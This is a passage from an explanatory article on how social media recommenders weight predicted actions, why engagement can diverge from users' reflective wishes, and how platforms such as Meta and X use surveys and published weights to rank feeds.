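To test the idea on real data, Fedorova and colleagues trained a language model to recommend young-adult books from Goodreads histories. They then added invented interactions with ten niche books and their authors to the histories of 80% of the mainstream readers. Recommendations improved significantly for the niche readers they were trying to help, and overall accuracy barely changed. The campaign was simulated, though, and getting 80% of mainstream readers to take part would be much harder than editing their records.

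### One score from many predictions

Even with perfect predictions of every action, the order of a feed depends on the weights in the ranking formula. A model might make these predictions for two posts:

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score at equal weights | Score if a comment counts ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.34 |

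Post A ranks higher if likes and comments count equally. The two posts tie at 0.13 when a comment counts three times as much as a like, and post B ranks higher at any weight above that, leading easily at ten times.

A company has to choose whether a comment counts for two likes or ten, because the answer depends on what it wants the feed to achieve and can't be determined from data alone. According to the newsletter Machine Learning At Scale, the code that X released in May 2026 still combined 22 predicted actions in a weighted sum that its engineers tuned. Companies commonly try several sets of weights in live tests and keep the set that does best on a broader measure, such as how many people return. Testing makes the choice of weights less arbitrary, but someone still has to choose the measure.

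### Facebook's points for comments

The best-known change in weights came in January 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's news feed would aim for "meaningful social interactions" between people and show less from businesses, brands and media. He expected people to spend less time on the site as a result, and argued that talking with friends was better for them than passively watching videos.

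The public learned Facebook's point values only in 2021, when Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal documents. A like earned a post one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a "significant" comment or reshare earned thirty. The documents also suggested that the company was motivated by worry about a decline in comments and other interactions during 2017.

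Under a rule of thirty to one, post B from the table scores 0.94 and post A scores 0.40. The formula counts B's comments the same whether they come from cousins congratulating a new mother or from strangers arguing about immigration. Facebook's own researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning towards outrage because it drew comments. One Polish party's team told the researchers that the party's posts had gone from about half negative to 80% negative. That was the party's own estimate, and politics in many countries was becoming angrier anyway, but people who post for a living had an obvious reason to respond to the new weights.

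Facebook later cut the weight of its "angry" reaction in stages, from five times that of a like to zero by September 2020, according to a 2021 *Washington Post* report by Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus.

### X's published weights

Outsiders learned Facebook's weights only from leaked documents, but X now publishes its own, as its predecessor, Twitter, did in 2023. In Twitter's weights, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that platforms tend to change such weights often, and that Twitter had already updated its published weights once by the time of the institute's analysis.

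X's January 2026 release left out the weights. The company added them on 13 August and has kept changing them since. The table compares the August values with those of early December. The August values come from Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, written for a Russian technology site. The December values come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who goes through each release with the help of an AI model.

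| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 | Weight in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Send by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 | −234 |

In August, a like was worth 0.5, a repost 1, and a reply or quote 5. A reply therefore counted as much as ten likes, as in the example of posts A and B.

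The weights multiply the predicted chance that a particular reader will take each action, not the number of people who have already taken it. Many people misread them when they came out, and a claim spread that one report cancels out 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). X's developers added a note the next day to explain the mistake. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so they need a large weight to have any influence. Because that ratio exceeds 468, the average post gains more from the chance of a like than it loses from the chance of a report.

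A small weight can mislead in the same way. X gives each predicted second of reading time a weight of 0.004. If the model enters time in plain seconds, an expected ten seconds on a post adds 0.04, as much as an 8% chance of a like did in August. Almost every post gets some reading time and few get a like, so reading time may affect the ranking a lot despite its small weight.

Rare actions can also change which of two posts with close scores ranks higher. With the August weights, post A scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.10, and post B scores 0.17. If there is also a 0.2% chance that the reader marks B "not interested", B's score falls by 0.086 to 0.084, below A's. The model therefore has to estimate very small probabilities well, using data from the few people who press the button.

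Mick reports that "not interested" now counts more heavily against a post. Its weight has grown by 29% since August, but the weight of a like has grown by 42%, so one "not interested" now counts as much as 79 likes, down from 86. Only the ratios between weights matter, because multiplying every weight by the same number would leave the order of the posts unchanged. "Not interested" therefore counts for less than it did relative to a like, but for more relative to a copied link, whose weight has stayed at 20.

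### Adjustments and loopholes

X's engineers also build in their own preferences for particular kinds of author and conversation. When two people follow each other, the code raises the reply weight for each one's original posts from 5 to 20. If post A's author and the reader followed each other, the post's August score would rise from 0.10 to 0.25 and it would beat post B. The bonus helps only if the model predicts that the reader might reply. *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (Moon, 2026) reported that in July 2026 X also began to favour people's friends when it orders the replies under a post.

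Further steps then adjust the total. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an author's second post in a feed keeps 62.5% of its score and the third about 44%, and the share never falls below 25%. Posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow keep 75%, so they need a score a third higher to rank equally with original posts from accounts the reader follows. Replies and reposts from followed accounts also keep 75%. These discounts apply whatever the model predicts about the reader.

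When the weights are public, people know which actions to ask for. Four days after the August release, Social Media Today's *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (2026) told brands that the best way to reach more people was to get users to share their posts, with a copied link counting as much as 40 likes. By December, Mick reports, the code contained a check for "copy link bait". It also had labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X's description, a post with the reply label gets no credit for predicted replies. Mick couldn't confirm that this rule was in force, because the last switch controlling it is missing from the public code.

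X has also tried to prevent organised attacks. Antipov explains that a negative reaction affects a post's ranking only if the person came across the post in their home feed, so a group that shares a link and reports the post together should have little effect on its score. The reports could still influence moderation, which has separate rules.

Outsiders can now check much of this. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch that people could run the ranking system outside the company. But outsiders don't have X's live data and can't confirm that the company runs exactly the code it publishes. They also can't tell from the code why a follow is worth eight likes in August and fewer than six in December.

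### Inferring value instead of setting weights

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2021), Smitha Milli, Luca Belli and Moritz Hardt proposed a way to avoid choosing the weights by hand. They treat a post's value to a reader as something that can't be observed directly, and likes, clicks and replies as imperfect signs of it. A statistical model uses all of these actions together to estimate the probability that the reader valued the post. They built a version for Twitter using data from millions of users.

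Such a model needs an anchor, because otherwise it would explain the data equally well if the unobserved quantity were called "anger" or "boredom". For Twitter, Milli, Belli and Hardt use the "see less often" button, an action whose meaning they are willing to assume. If someone presses it, they assume that person did not value the post. If someone doesn't press it, they draw no firm conclusion, because most people ignore the button even when a post annoys them.

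A simplified version with invented numbers shows how an anchor can reveal what other actions mean. Assume that people press the button on 1% of the posts they don't value, and never on posts they do value. Suppose that they press it on 0.4% of the posts they click and on 0.05% of the posts they like. Then:

share of clicked posts not valued = 0.4% / 1% = 40%

share of liked posts not valued = 0.05% / 1% = 5%

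Without anyone having to decide how many clicks a like is worth, a click now means a 60% chance that the reader valued the post, and a like means a 95% chance.

The arithmetic works only if the 1% is the same whatever else the reader did. The method's main assumption is that once you know whether someone valued a post, their other actions tell you nothing more about whether they will press the button. This is easy to doubt, because people who click on a post are paying attention and may be readier to open a menu and complain. If they press the button on 2% of the posts they don't value, the share of clicked posts that they don't value falls from 40% to 20%, which makes a click a much better sign that they value a post. Designers can build links of this kind into the model if they think of them.

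The anchor can also fail. Someone might press "see less often" on a post they valued because they have seen enough of the subject for one day. Even when the anchor works, choosing it is a judgement about what counts as value, much like choosing the weights. The advantage is that other people can see this judgement and dispute it more easily than they could dispute a weight of 0.708.

Milli, Belli and Hardt checked their Twitter model mainly by asking whether its results made sense, because there was no independent record of what readers valued to compare them with. Such a record would be useful in a case like Marta's. She has never pressed "see less often" on a celebrity clip, so a model anchored to that button would count the clips as something she values, whatever she thinks of them the next morning.

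## Why can behaviour differ from what people want on reflection?

Economists often trust what people do more than what they say, for good reasons. Marta can say in a survey that she wants language lessons without giving anything up, but watching one takes twelve minutes of her evening, so she has a reason to choose carefully. Choices are also far more plentiful than survey answers and hard to fake. Anyone can give a worthy documentary five stars in a second, but they have to play it for an hour to get it into a viewing log.

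There is a moral argument too. If a company overrides Marta's clicks because its staff think she should be learning Portuguese, it is being paternalistic, and it knows very little about her life. She may have come home from a long shift wanting exactly what she clicked.

Learning from behaviour can also make people better off. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings produced substantial gains for consumers compared with one bestseller list for everybody, though some people gained much more than others. But economists normally calculate such gains from people's choices, so the result doesn't show whether those choices were good.

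Behaviour is better evidence of what people want when they have to give something up for it, as when they pay to renew a subscription. When a site plays the next video automatically, a viewer has to act to refuse it. Watching takes less effort than stopping, but the log still records it as a choice. The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that observers can't infer a person's preferences from her actions. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophy paper, applies this criticism to recommenders that rely on behaviour alone.

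### Two selves and a bowl of crisps

Suppose a party guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes somebody will move it out of reach. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use this example to introduce a model of a person with two selves. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts to whatever is in front of it. "System 2" looks ahead and decides whether to open a site at all.

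Four quantities determine what happens when this person watches a stream of videos:

- Value (v) is what System 2 gets from an average video while it still wants to watch.
- Span (q) is the chance, after each video, that System 2 wants another. It wants 1/(1 − q) videos on average.
- Moreishness (p) is the chance that a video appeals to System 1. If it does, the person goes straight on to the next video without considering whether to leave.
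- The outside option (W) is what System 2 would get from spending the same time on something else, such as sleep.

A session has two phases. Until System 2 has had enough, it gains v − W from each video on average. After that it gains nothing from watching and loses W per video, but it can't leave until System 1 loses interest, which takes another p/(1 − p) videos on average. Adding the phases together gives:

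net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, System 2 stays away from the site and both figures are zero.

Now suppose Marta values Portuguese lessons and celebrity clips equally and wants four of either. The only difference is that the clips are more moreish. The outside option is worth 1 per video.

| | Portuguese lessons | Celebrity clips |
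|---|---|---|
| Value, v | 2 | 2 |
| Span, q | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Moreishness, p | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Videos she wants | 4 | 4 |
| Extra videos she watches anyway | 0.25 | 3 |
| Session length | 4.25 | 7 |
| Net benefit | 3.75 | 1 |

A site that ranks by session length will choose the clips, although the lessons leave Marta much better off. More detailed records of the session's length wouldn't help, because the model also predicts a seven-video session for content with no moreishness and a span of 6/7, and that session would be worth 7 to her instead of 1.

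If engineers keep making the clips more moreish, sessions keep getting longer until p reaches 0.8. At that point Marta watches eight videos on average and her net benefit is zero. If p rises any further, the site is no longer worth opening, so she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this could explain why some people who delete their accounts had been among the heaviest users.

The company in this model wants only to make Marta happy, but it mistakenly treats session length as a measure of her happiness. Removing the profit motive would therefore not by itself fix the problem.

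### When longer viewing is good news

Engagement can still be a useful guide. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content differs from the content that is best for the person, the engaging content must be more moreish, or have a longer span and a lower value, or both.

The second possibility requires no lapse of self-control. A compact Portuguese course might have a value of 3 and a span of 0.5, and a padded one a value of 1.5 and a span of 0.8. With no moreishness, Marta watches two videos of the compact course for a benefit of 4, and five of the padded one for a benefit of 2.5. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) also treats engagement and utility as separate quantities, for users who always choose the best item on offer.

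Conversely, maximising engagement works nearly as well as maximising welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Suppose p never exceeds 0.05, every value is within 0.1 of 2, and the best content produces four-video sessions. By the paper's formula, maximising engagement then loses at most about 0.9 out of a benefit of around 4.

Some moreishness can even benefit the user. If more gripping clips are also more enjoyable, so that v = 2 + p in Marta's example, her net benefit rises from 4 with no moreishness to 5 at p = 0.5. It then falls to zero at about p = 0.88, where engagement peaks. A site that tracked only engagement would see steady improvement from p = 0 to that peak.

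The company can't observe p, q or v directly, but it can look for clues. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip far more than of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Other signs would be people leaving as soon as a break reminder appears, or sessions getting longer while fewer people visit. Surveys can also help, but they have their own problems. All of these tests depend on a judgement about how autoplay or a break affects people, which the data alone can't provide.

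### How much use is down to self-control?

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tried to measure the problem with a field experiment, which they describe in *Digital Addiction* (2022) and in a 2026 policy brief of the same name. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook adverts. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

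One treatment paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that using them is partly a habit.

Another treatment gave people a tool for setting daily time limits on each app, starting the next day. Nobody paid them to use it, but 89% did, and average app use fell by 22 minutes a day (16%) over twelve weeks. They were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks. Their willingness to pay for limits on their own phone use is evidence that complaints about screen time are more than talk.

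Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. Unlike the measured reductions, this estimate depends on the model. It also covers everything people did in those apps and browsers, so we can't use it to work out how much of the excess came from recommendations.

Participants varied widely around the average. Self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%. In the opening survey, about 42% didn't want to change how much they used their phones. A recommender that treated everyone's viewing as a lapse in self-control would be wrong about many people.

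People can also overuse social media and still benefit greatly from it overall. Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American social media users. Estimates of what people gain from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. Paying people to cut down improved their overall well-being score by a modest 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration. Happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly.

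The participants were volunteers, and the researchers guided them through setting limits that matched their own goals, which probably increased the tool's effect. But reweighting the sample to resemble the national population raised the estimate of self-control problems. The experiment also predates much of the growth of short video.

A newer study by Renjie Bao of Princeton, whose abstract is quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026), looked at an American app for short dramas with episodes of about a minute. Bao used the prices for topping up credit to infer how much people planned to watch, and found that paying users watched 82.1% more than they intended. The estimated reach of temptation averaged 11.2 minutes, which is short compared with a whole drama but long compared with an episode, so each new episode can renew the temptation before it has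 passed. The 82.1% figure covers only paying users of one app, and it relies on Bao having inferred their plans correctly from their purchases.

Real people may also be less able to protect themselves than the users in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, whose System 2 accounts for their weak self-control and keeps them away when a visit isn't worth it. Participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment consistently underestimated how much they would use the apps. Someone who makes that mistake could keep opening a site long after the model's users would have quit.

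### Does prediction favour impulse?

In Marta's example, clips happened to be harder to stop watching than lessons. But in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that recommenders will tend to favour impulsive behaviour because of how they learn. Lerman uses "functional misalignment" to mean a structural mismatch between the observable, predictable behaviour a system optimises and what people want, need or value. This mismatch can exist even when the system works exactly as its designers intended.

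Lerman proposes three causes. Fast emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and more similar across people, so they are easier to learn from, especially when people have too much information. Recommendations then affect behaviour, which becomes the next round of training data. Finally, small effects on individuals can add up to large ones when millions of people use the same system.

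Lerman gives an example without personalisation, the MusicLab experiment, which ranked unknown songs by how often earlier visitors had downloaded them. Songs that got an early lead gained more attention. A few came to dominate, but which ones varied widely between identical copies of the experiment. The songs' quality, as measured in a control group, predicted their success poorly.

This is good evidence that behaviour can be a poor measure of quality once a ranking has influenced it. It is weaker evidence for the claim about impulse, since downloading a popular song isn't obviously more impulsive than downloading an obscure one. Lerman's paper is a conceptual argument and doesn't measure whether impulsive choices are easier to predict. Plenty of deliberate behaviour is very predictable, such as watching the same news programme every evening. A company could test the claim by comparing its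 prediction errors for videos people later regret watching with its errors for videos they are glad they watched.

### Separating temptation from value

If behaviour mixes two kinds of wanting, it might be possible to separate them. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, do this by combining choices with ratings. They give every item two scores for each person. Enrichment is what the person really wants to get from it, and temptation is its immediate pull. Both affect what people choose and how they rate it, but in different proportions:

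choice score = c × enrichment + (1 − c) × temptation

rating score = f × enrichment + (1 − f) × temptation

The method's central assumption is that f is larger than c, meaning that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it. Suppose c is 0.25 and f is 0.75 for Marta, and the site has a Lisbon travel show as well as the lessons and clips.

| | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
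|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese lesson | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Lisbon travel show | 6 | 5 | 5.25 | 5.75 |
| Celebrity clip | 3 | 9 | 7.5 | 4.5 |

The site learns about the last two columns from what Marta chooses and how she rates it. Each row gives two equations with two unknowns, so the site can solve for enrichment and temptation. If c and f were equal, the two equations would be identical and the site could not separate enrichment from temptation.

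Even if the site knows the enrichment scores, it shouldn't necessarily recommend the lesson, because what people watch depends on their alternatives. One of the paper's authors chose *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do.

Suppose Marta's alternative is another app with a choice score of 5 and an enrichment of 1. If the site recommends only the lesson, she leaves for the other app and gets an enrichment of 1. If it recommends the clip, she watches it and gets 3. If it recommends the travel show, which is just tempting enough to keep her, she gets 6. But if her alternative is sleep, with the same choice score and an enrichment of 9, the site should recommend the lesson, because she will ignore it and go to bed. Few companies seem likely to adopt that policy.

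Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to recommend, in each round, the item with the highest expected enrichment, taking the alternatives into account. This holds if the site knows everything except which alternative is available at the time. In simulations with 1,000 users, the method beat recommenders that used clicks or ratings alone, even when it estimated the scores from past data. When the site's items were more enriching than the alternatives, ranking by clicks did better than ranking by ratings because it kept people on the site.

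A further test used real film ratings from the site MovieLens. Those data don't record which films people saw recommended and passed over, so the researchers had to simulate that part. They assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings, so the test couldn't check whether ratings are more reflective than choices. Using the method also requires knowing how enriching people's alternatives are on average, which would probably mean asking them.

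People may also reflect on the wrong thing when they give a rating. Anwar and colleagues' method would treat the five stars that Netflix viewers gave the Ukraine documentary as a sign of enrichment, even if the viewers were only expressing admiration.

### What return visits reveal

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, avoid ratings and look at when people come back. The researchers, who worked at Meta, start from the idea that a session someone valued makes them more likely to return for a long time, while a session that was merely moreish has a strong effect that soon wears off. The rate of visits is:

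rate = μ + Σ (α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

Here μ is the person's basic rate, s is the time since an earlier visit, and the sum runs over all earlier visits. The first term in the brackets is the effect of moreishness and the second is the effect of value. Each α is the average number of extra visits that a session directly triggers, and each β is how fast the effect fades. The method assumes that β₁ is larger than β₂.

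For example, suppose a session of clips and a session of lessons each lead to half an extra visit, with β₁ = 2 per day for the clips and β₂ = 0.1 per day for the lessons. Straight afterwards, the clips add 1 visit per day to Marta's rate and the lessons add 0.05. Three days later, the clips add about 0.002 and the lessons 0.037, roughly fifteen times as much. By comparing the timing of many visits with what Marta watched before each one, the system can learn separately what makes her want more straight away and what she values.

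Agarwal and colleagues prove that this separation is possible under mild conditions if people behave as the model describes. They tested it only on synthetic data, and they explicitly leave out long-term addiction. That is a serious gap, because the *Digital Addiction* experiment found that a temporary cut in use still had an effect six weeks later. If the habit of watching clips lasts for weeks, the method will wrongly count it as value. It could also undervalue a good Portuguese course, since someone who finishes it has less reason to come back.

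### Whose reflection counts?

All of these approaches require deciding which of a person's wishes to respect. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat System 2's preferences as the person's "actual" preferences. This is an assumption of the model that no amount of viewing data could prove.

*Recommended Selves* offers one way to defend giving more weight to what people want on reflection, by appealing to second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. If Marta wants to watch clips but wishes she didn't want to, a recommender that keeps showing them to her works against a desire she identifies with more closely. But people can also pick up second-order desires from a disapproving parent or from articles about productivity, and may be happier without those desires.

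It is also unclear when Marta is reflecting properly. On Sunday afternoon she plans a week of Portuguese, but she isn't tired and won't have to do the lessons until later. At midnight she knows exactly how tired she is. The next morning she regrets the clips, perhaps because she has forgotten how much she needed a laugh. At each of these times she knows something that she doesn't know at the others. What she reports at any of them may also be inaccurate, because she wants to sound disciplined or misremembers the evening.

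Anwar and colleagues reply that their recommender isn't really paternalistic, because any system has to choose which "self" to serve, and ranking by clicks serves the impulsive one. They suggest letting people choose between the two kinds of recommender at sign-up, and predict that people would always pick the enriching one. The first point is convincing, since ranking by engagement is no more neutral than ranking by anything else. The prediction is less convincing because it assumes that the reflective self makes the choice, so it can't show that the choice should bind Marta at midnight.

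Payments for time limits provide better support because they show, without any guesswork about people's true selves, that some people want protection from their own later choices. In their brief, Allcott and colleagues propose a related test for product features. A feature is addictive if people use it in the moment but would prefer not to have it when choosing in advance, and just engaging if they would happily choose it in advance. Both kinds can increase the time people spend, so usage figures alone can't distinguish them.

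Even when people agree on what benefits a person, they can judge a recommendation by different standards. Uğurel and Yabe, who study recommendations for outings, compare two. A system could recommend an outing only if it will probably leave the person no worse off than staying at home, or only if it is nearly as good as the best outing available. A pleasant trip to a mediocre café might meet the first standard but fail the second, stricter one, so somebody has to decide which standard the system should use.

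People can keep some control over that decision. In the *Digital Addiction* experiment, some participants could override their limits immediately, some had to wait two, five or twenty minutes, and others couldn't override them at all. A wait lets someone who really needs the app get back to it, while moving the decision away from the moment of temptation. Most phones and platforms already offer some kind of limit, but few people use them, partly because the settings are hard to find in the menus. Switching limits on by default would reach many more people, including those who are content with how much they watch, but someone other than the user would have to choose the initial limit.

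## What changes when platforms ask users what they want?

A site can ask Marta what she thinks of her celebrity clips, but not after every video, because she would soon stop answering. Most people already ignore the feedback buttons. Platforms therefore survey a small random sample of viewers and train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered.

### From a few answers to a score

Surveys have an advantage over likes and feedback buttons because a platform can send them to a random sample of users, including those who rarely engage. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, review the public evidence and summarise a day-long workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven large platforms. They point out that a small share of users often produces most of the engagement, and that some people use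 feedback buttons far more than others.

Those viewers can still ignore the question, and the ones who answer may differ from the ones who don't. Suppose a site asks 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 occasional users whether they enjoyed a video. Of the heavy users, 100 answer and 70 say yes. Of the occasional users, only 20 answer and 8 say yes. Overall, 78 of the 120 answers are positive, or 65%. Dividing each group's answers by its response rate, much as engineers correct clicks for position, gives a lower figure:

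(70/0.10 + 8/0.02) / 2,000 = 1,100/2,000 = 55%

This weighting corrects only for differences the site can observe, such as age, country and past activity. If the occasional users who disliked the video tended to close the question without answering, the estimate will still be too high, and each answer from a satisfied occasional user now counts fifty times.

Even then, the site has answers about only a tiny fraction of what people watch. It extends them with a small model that takes the main ranking model's predictions as inputs. The main model has already learned from an enormous number of clicks and likes, so the small one only has to learn how those predictions relate to survey answers. It might find, for example, that

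P(yes) = σ(−1 + 8 × P(like) + P(watch to the end))

where σ is the logistic function. If the main model gives Marta a 2% chance of liking the celebrity clip and a 70% chance of finishing it, her predicted chance of saying yes is 47%. For the Portuguese lesson, with chances of 15% and 40%, it is 65%. The site can calculate both figures without ever having surveyed her.

The last step is to add this prediction to the ranking formula. The clip's expected viewing time is 3.0 minutes and the lesson's is 1.2, so the lesson ranks higher only if a "yes" predicted with certainty counts for more than about ten minutes of viewing. The company has to choose this weight, and if it chooses a small one, Marta's screen will look the same as before.

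The predictions can also be poor. One platform told the workshop that its predicted answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with users' real answers. Predictions that weak account for only about 4% of the variation in those answers, so the model could improve feeds on average while often misjudging individual viewers.

### Meta's question about interests

In January 2026, Meta described how it uses this method on Facebook Reels, a feed of short videos. Each day it picks some viewing sessions at random and asks the viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from 1 to 5. It weights the answers to correct for sampling and non-response, converts them to yes or no, and trains a small model to predict them. The small model uses the main model's predictions and information about the video and the viewer's behaviour. Meta uses the small model's predictions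 as scores, giving high-scoring videos a modest boost in the ranking and moving low-scoring ones down. It also uses the scores at the retrieval stage to find more candidates that suit each person.

The survey showed that Meta's earlier rules for guessing people's interests had worked badly. Their precision, the share of predicted matches that viewers agreed were matches, was 48.3%. The new model raised it to 63.2%. Recall, the share of real matches that the system found, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%, and overall accuracy from 59.5% to 71.5%. Together, these figures imply that viewers considered about 39% of the videos a match. For every 1,000 videos, that gives roughly:

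| | Earlier rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted matches | 369 | 411 |
| Predicted matches that viewers confirmed | 178 | 260 |
| Real matches that the system missed | 215 | 133 |

The earlier rules were an easy baseline to beat. Predicting that no video would match would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the rules were. The new model does clearly better than either, but more than a third of its predicted matches are still wrong.

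Meta also ran a live test on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose 5.4% and low ones fell 6.84%. Total engagement rose 5.2%, and "integrity violations", Meta's term for content that breaks its rules, fell 0.34%. The company reports that retention, meaning how many people keep using the app, also improved.

Because engagement and survey ratings rose together, the survey probably helped mainly by correcting mistakes about what viewers would enjoy. That wouldn't help Marta, who could truthfully give the celebrity clip a 5 and still wish she had spent the evening on Portuguese. The word "interests" can mean what a person cares about or whatever holds her attention, and the model will learn whichever meaning most respondents had in mind.

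### Choosing the question

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) treats questionnaire answers as directly reflecting a user's "true satisfaction". People who run such surveys have reason to be more cautious. Several participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had found that answers differed greatly depending on whether people were asked if a post made them angry or if it would make other people angry. Researchers have long used the indirect question, about other people, because respondents may not want to admit things about themselves.

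Respondents also tend to rate generously. Participants said it was hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Being "worth your time" is a low standard that most videos meet, so asking about it does little to distinguish good videos from excellent ones. One YouTube survey addressed this by offering one negative answer, "not good", and four positive ones, ending with "absolutely outstanding".

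A company's reasons for running a survey can also influence its wording. Several platforms had tried different questions until they found some whose answers agreed with their existing measures of quality. The review notes that an innocuous question can then help justify a more controversial change to the ranking. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its measures of misinformation. Answers to a question chosen for that reason are weak evidence that users asked for less misinformation, though reducing it may well be a good idea.

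Still, surveys can change a feed noticeably. In 2020, Facebook tested ranking political posts partly by users' predicted answers to the "worth your time" question. Over 15 days, views of misinformation fell by 12%.

### Asking people whether they will come back

Platforms can also choose a question based on how well its answers predict retention. *Retentive Relevance*, a paper by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta for the 2026 ICWSM conference on social media, compares three questions about recommended videos. The researchers collected answers in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025 and weighted them to correct for non-response. The questions appeared at random right after a video, even if the viewer had skipped it.

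They then tested whether each answer helped predict if the person would return the next day. The baseline model already used 28 days of history, the person's activity that day and their reactions to the video.

| Survey | What it asked | Answers | Accuracy of next-day prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 78.0% |
| Worth Your Time | Whether the video was worth the viewer's time | 76,263 | 78.0% |
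| Interest Matching | How far the video matched the viewer's interests | 58,872 | 78.2% |
| Retentive Relevance | How likely the viewer was to return to the platform for more posts like it | 63,708 | 83.0% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. It also raised accuracy from 73% to 76% for people with little history on the platform.

The Retentive Relevance, Worth Your Time and Interest Matching surveys overlap, but they don't measure the same thing. When the researchers averaged each user's answers within each type of content, Retentive Relevance had a correlation of 0.63 with Worth Your Time and 0.58 with Interest Matching. For content such as learning and DIY, it correlated more strongly with Worth Your Time (0.69) than with Interest Matching (0.55). For celebrities, technology and fashion, the order was reversed, with 0.51 for Worth Your Time and 0.65 for Interest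 Matching. So whether people said they would come back for more celebrity videos was a better guide to their interests than to whether they thought the videos were worth their time.

Retentive Relevance asks people to predict their own behaviour, which they can do without endorsing it. A smoker can say that she is very likely to buy another packet while hoping that she won't. Marta could likewise answer "very likely" after watching a celebrity clip at midnight, and the company would be right to expect her back. Her answers, like her return visits, would also undervalue a course she had just finished. The question serves the platform's goal of retention, which may not match her considered interests.

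The comparison also shows how a company could ignore those interests without meaning to. Of the three questions, Worth Your Time probably comes closest to asking what someone thinks on reflection, but it didn't improve predictions of who would return. A company that selects its surveys by how well they predict retention would drop it.

To use the answers in ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a viewer would say "likely" or "very likely" rather than "unlikely" or "very unlikely". They left out neutral answers because including them made the predictions worse. The ranking system then adjusts a video's score only when the predicted probability p is fairly high or low:

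- If p is above 0.76, add a fixed bonus α.
- If p is below 0.38, subtract β × (0.38 − p).
- Otherwise, leave the score alone.

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, for instance, a video with p = 0.8 would gain 0.1, and one with p = 0.2 would lose 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09. The researchers set the upper threshold so that 80% of the predictions above it would be correct. They aimed for only 60% of the predictions below the lower threshold to be correct, so up to two in five demoted videos may be ones that viewers would have returned for.

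The test of the new ranking lasted 14 days. Sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error of 0.026, which is three extra sessions in every 10,000. Likes rose by 0.17% and skips fell by 0.19%. Complaints fell by more, with reported content down 1.36%, other negative feedback down 1.53%, and presses of "not interested" down 2.6%. The paper labels these changes both as percentages and as percentage points, but they are probably percentages, since the number of sessions per user isn't itself a percentage.

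Fewer complaints are a benefit. Bakhshi and colleagues argue that ranking by people's stated intentions can reconcile growth with responsibility, but they acknowledge that their results cover only next-day return and a two-week test, and don't establish that users benefit in the longer run.

A test that lasts only a few weeks can wrongly suggest that low-quality content is good for business. Cunningham and colleagues describe a group of Facebook users whose feeds the company ranked with fewer penalties for things like clickbait. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but it had recovered and was rising after three months.

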